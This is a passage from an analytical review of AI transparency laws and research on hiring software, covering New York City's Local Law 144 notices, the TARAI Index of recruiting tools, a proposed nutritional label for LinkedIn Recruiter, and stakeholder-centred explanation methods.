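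Two laws on the developers of the most powerful models fit the six kinds less well. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents. The deadline for reporting is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

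A published framework describes a company's procedures, including how it will assess its models. It is a disclosure in the ordinary sense, but the review uses that term for notices that people are dealing with AI. It is not quite an assessment either, because it need not contain results for any particular model. Widening "disclosure" to cover published documents would include frameworks.

Incident reports need their own category. The six kinds cover information about a system's design, testing or normal use, while an incident report is made after something goes wrong. Sloane and Wüllhorst warn that their list is not comprehensive, so adding a seventh kind would not contradict them. It would also make the lack of a column for recipients matter more, because incident reports go to state officials, and the public may learn only what those officials release.

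## Fitting the information to the people who use it

Information about an AI system can reach the right person and still be useless if it does not help with their decisions. Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues address this problem in an earlier paper, *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems* (2023). They argue that nobody can make a system perfectly transparent to everyone, so the information should suit a particular profession.

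The review makes limited use of this work. Sloane and Wüllhorst cite the 2023 paper for the claim that "universally perfect AI transparency is unachievable", and their conclusion lists "profession-specific disclosures" among the compliance methods they hope researchers will develop. They did not use contextual transparency to code the regulations, so a reader can accept either their counts or the approach without accepting the other.

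### A label for recruiters

Contextual transparency has three principles, which work as steps. NYU Tandon's *Better transparency*, a summary from the New York University engineering school where Sloane then worked, describes them roughly as follows:

1. Find out who relies on the system at work, how they use it and what they need to know to do their job better. Researchers can use surveys or interviews for this.
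2. Establish how the system works, including what data it uses and how it delivers its results.
3. Design the information for a stated outcome, such as a more diverse pool of job candidates.

Stating an outcome gives researchers something to test. An employer can comply with a duty to notify without anyone asking whether the notice helped.

Sloane and colleagues applied the steps to LinkedIn Recruiter, a tool for finding job candidates. Recruiters type Boolean searches, which combine keywords with AND, OR and NOT, and receive a ranked list of people. The recruiters in the study typically checked the results instead of trusting the ranking blindly, and often went back to change their keywords. They also said that not knowing how the system worked made it harder to recruit for diversity.

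The proposed remedy is a "nutritional label" that appears with the search results. Its "passive" factors describe how the system works in general, and its "active" factors describe how it handled the particular search. Suppose a recruiter searches for "accountant AND Spanish". The passive part might explain which sections of a profile the software reads, and the active part might show that "Spanish" excluded most of the accountants. The recruiter could then try "Spanish OR bilingual".

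Sloane and colleagues suggest testing the label by interviewing recruiters, asking them to keep diaries of their work and, if possible, running an A/B test in which only some recruiters see the label. NYU Tandon reports no results from any such test, and the paper calls the label a prototype. The interviews already done are decent evidence that recruiters want to know more about the rankings, but not that the label would improve a search or widen the pool of candidates.

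Recruiting software has also changed since 2023. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 and found that generative AI was helping to define job requirements, write interview rubrics and summarize conversations with candidates. A label on a ranked list would not cover these uses. The three steps could still produce something useful, but the researchers would have to follow the whole hiring process and probably design several labels.

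### What software companies disclose

Outsiders can interview recruiters, but they can't easily find out how a commercial product works. Sloane's next project ran into this difficulty. In *The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index* (2025), Simpson and Sloane present a public database of recruiting software, which they hope will go "beyond compliance checklists".

Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, describe how they selected a set of recruiting products. They held more than 100 interviews with recruiters, other human resources staff and software developers between 2021 and 2025. They also identified 450 products used in recruiting from the names of 1,069 exhibitors at four years of a large industry conference. They kept 113 products that appeared in both the interviews and the conference lists, or more than once in either.

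The database records four things about each product:

- its functionality, including whether AI eliminates, scores or ranks candidates;
- the company's claims, such as saving recruiters time;
- the assumptions behind the product, such as the idea that a skills test predicts success in a job;
- its "AI clarity", which is "clear" if the company explains both what the AI is for and how it works, and "unclear" if it explains neither.

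The team found that companies often described ordinary features well but AI badly. Loxo, which makes applicant-tracking software, gave concrete examples of what it automated but attributed its ranking of candidates to "proprietary algorithms". Findem advertised "source and match AI" without making clear what the software matched. Companies also used "AI" for simple automation, such as a form that rejects applicants without the required license, so a buyer might be unable to tell such a form from software that ranks people. Companies also commonly attributed bias to recruiters rather than technology.

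Simpson and colleagues give examples of vague descriptions but don't report how many products received each clarity rating, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem is. They took their information about the products from the companies' own websites. A "clear" rating therefore means that a company describes its AI well, but the AI may still be bad at choosing candidates.

Recruiters and managers who tried the database exposed two further problems. The team had listed the payroll company ADP as having no AI, which confused a manager who regularly used ADP's AI features. The team then found that it had mistaken ADP's own ranking service for another company's add-on. Two other participants said they would use the "clear" rating to draw up a shortlist of products to buy, although it rates marketing copy rather than software. The project deserves credit for testing the database on users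 and reporting these problems, and the LinkedIn label needs to be tested on users too.

### One hiring notice, three readers

A real hiring notice shows how much readers' needs can differ. EBG's *Automated Employment Decision Tool (AEDT) Notice 02/28/2025* (2025) covers jobs in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires such notices. EBG tells candidates that it will use software to evaluate their "job-relevant skills and qualifications", that the software is only one part of the process, and that a person always makes the final decision. It links to a bias audit and a privacy policy, and gives an email address for questions about accommodations.

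| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What would help | What EBG provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Whether to rely on a score or look further down the list | Which requirements the software scores, and what it does when a résumé omits one | Neither, since the notice is for candidates |
| Rejected candidate | Whether to ask for a review, correct an error or complain | Whether the software contributed to the rejection, and which qualifications it considered | A general statement and an email address |
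| Auditor | Whether the software disadvantages any group | Selection rates by group, the data behind them, and how much weight recruiters give the score | A link to an existing audit |

EBG's notice does not list any skills or qualifications. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to notify candidates of the "job qualifications and characteristics" that the software will use. EBG may list these elsewhere, such as in each job advertisement, but a candidate who reads only this notice will not learn them.

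The promise of a human decision is not much help to a rejected candidate either, because software could remove them from the list before a manager makes the final choice. In its *AEDT FAQ*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains that an "employment decision" under the law includes screening as well as the final decision to hire.

Employers also have to give notice at least ten business days before they use the software, before there is any result to explain. Early notice suits candidates who need an accommodation, but rejected candidates need a second message that explains whether the software played a part, which requirement it found missing and whom to contact about a mistake. A label next to the scores would serve recruiters better, and access to applicant data would serve auditors better, though employers could not publish that data without exposing personal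 details. Rewriting the public notice would not be enough for all three groups.

### Including the people affected

Sloane and colleagues have applied contextual transparency in ways that favor recruiters. The 2023 paper also mentions "stakeholder groups", so the approach does not exclude job candidates, but the LinkedIn label is for recruiters and the TARAI Index is for recruiters and researchers. At the index's first design workshop, participants played a recruiter, a software buyer and an AI auditor, but nobody played a job candidate.

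Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, offer a method that makes this omission less likely. Julia Stoyanovich also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Their playbook asks the people who build a system to work through four components in order:

1. Stakeholders: everyone with an interest in understanding the system, including the people it affects.
2. Goals: what each of them wants from an explanation. The six options are validity, trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, and recourse, which means being able to act against a result.
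3. Purpose: the question that the explanation has to answer, such as "why was this loan rejected?"
4. Methods: the technical means of answering it. The builders choose whether to explain the data, the algorithm or the outcome, and whether to cover one case or the whole system.

A rejected loan applicant will probably want recourse and an explanation of their own case, while an auditor checking fairness needs to understand the whole system. The order of the components also makes it easier to spot explanations that are accurate but useless. If a lender rejects someone because of age, saying so explains the decision but gives the applicant nothing they can change.

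Bell and colleagues illustrate the playbook with software that Portugal's national employment agency uses to rate unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counselors use the ratings when they assign help such as retraining. The developers created explanations for the counselors and for policymakers but did not consider the unemployed people. Someone wrongly rated low risk could miss out on help and would have good reason to appeal. Bell and colleagues applied the playbook in hindsight, so the case does not test it.

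Tailoring information to each group could make AI systems harder to compare. If every employer designed its own label, a regulator would struggle to tell which software was worse. The TARAI Index avoids much of this problem by recording the same four things about every product in language that recruiters use. The label can differ between recruiters and candidates as long as all recruiters get the same one. Even a uniform format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that recruiting software makes several different predictions, such as whether a person meets the requirements and whether that person will reply. Reducing them to one "AI match score" makes products harder to compare.

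### When information is not enough

Better information may not lead to better decisions. In Portugal, the explanations made counselors more confident but somewhat reduced the quality of their decisions. Results were also mixed in *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of job interviews scored by AI. Transparency brought interviewees' stress and attempts to impress closer to the levels seen with a human evaluator. But evaluators who saw the AI's scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgment, even though the scores did not distinguish honest from deceptive behavior.

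These results are hard to reconcile with the LinkedIn study, in which recruiters said they double-checked the rankings. People may misjudge how much software influences them. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed also believed they had the final say, even though AI was shaping the criteria and summaries they used. The lack of tests of the nutritional label therefore matters more, because a label could increase recruiters' trust in a ranking without helping them spot its mistakes.

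Smith (2025) raises a different objection in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, arguing that treating automated decisions as an information problem distracts from questions of power. Smith writes about governments, where an agency can explain why its software refused someone benefits without revealing the commercial interests or biased data behind the system. Several organizations may share responsibility for the software, and trade secrecy can protect it from scrutiny. Smith does not dismiss transparency but also wants public oversight and a role for citizens in how governments adopt these systems.

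The objection applies to hiring too. New York City's rules require employers to explain how candidates can request an alternative selection process but do not require them to provide one, according to ADP's *NYC Adopts Final Rule on Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A candidate could receive a perfect explanation and still have no alternative to the software. This is a good reason to add rights to a transparency law but a poor reason to oppose transparency itself, because candidates can hardly contest the use of software they do not know about.

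### Who decides what compliance means

Sloane and Wüllhorst share some of Smith's concerns. They warn that transparency mandates do not automatically fix structural problems, such as the concentration of power in the small, homogeneous groups that design and govern AI. They also do not present their list of six kinds of mandate as best practice, and they caution against using it "in a check box manner".

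EBG's notice shows why the warning is needed. It discloses the use of software, links to an audit and promises a human decision, all in about a hundred words. These elements relate to three of the six kinds of mandate, but a candidate learns almost nothing from them about how the software will judge an application.

Sloane and Wüllhorst want independent researchers, not corporate lawyers, to develop the methods for complying with AI laws, to avoid "corporate capture of compliance". Illinois is a recent example of how such capture could happen. Since January 2026, state law has required employers to notify workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. In May, the state's Department of Human Rights proposed that notices cover how employers use the technology and what kinds of data it uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment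 Decisions* (2026).

The department temporarily withdrew the proposal in June, leaving the duty to notify in force but its content unclear. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) suggests that the withdrawn text is still a helpful guide to what the state may require. This is sensible advice, but without detailed rules, employers and their lawyers have to decide for themselves how much to tell applicants.

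Bell and colleagues would give most of the responsibility to technologists, who know the available methods and can apply them at the lowest cost. But many of them work for the companies that have to comply, so this could lead to the corporate control that Sloane and Wüllhorst want to avoid. Independent researchers have less of a conflict of interest, but the TARAI team often could not find out how a product worked. A regulator could address both problems by requiring software companies to supply the facts and paying independent researchers to test draft notices on job candidates.
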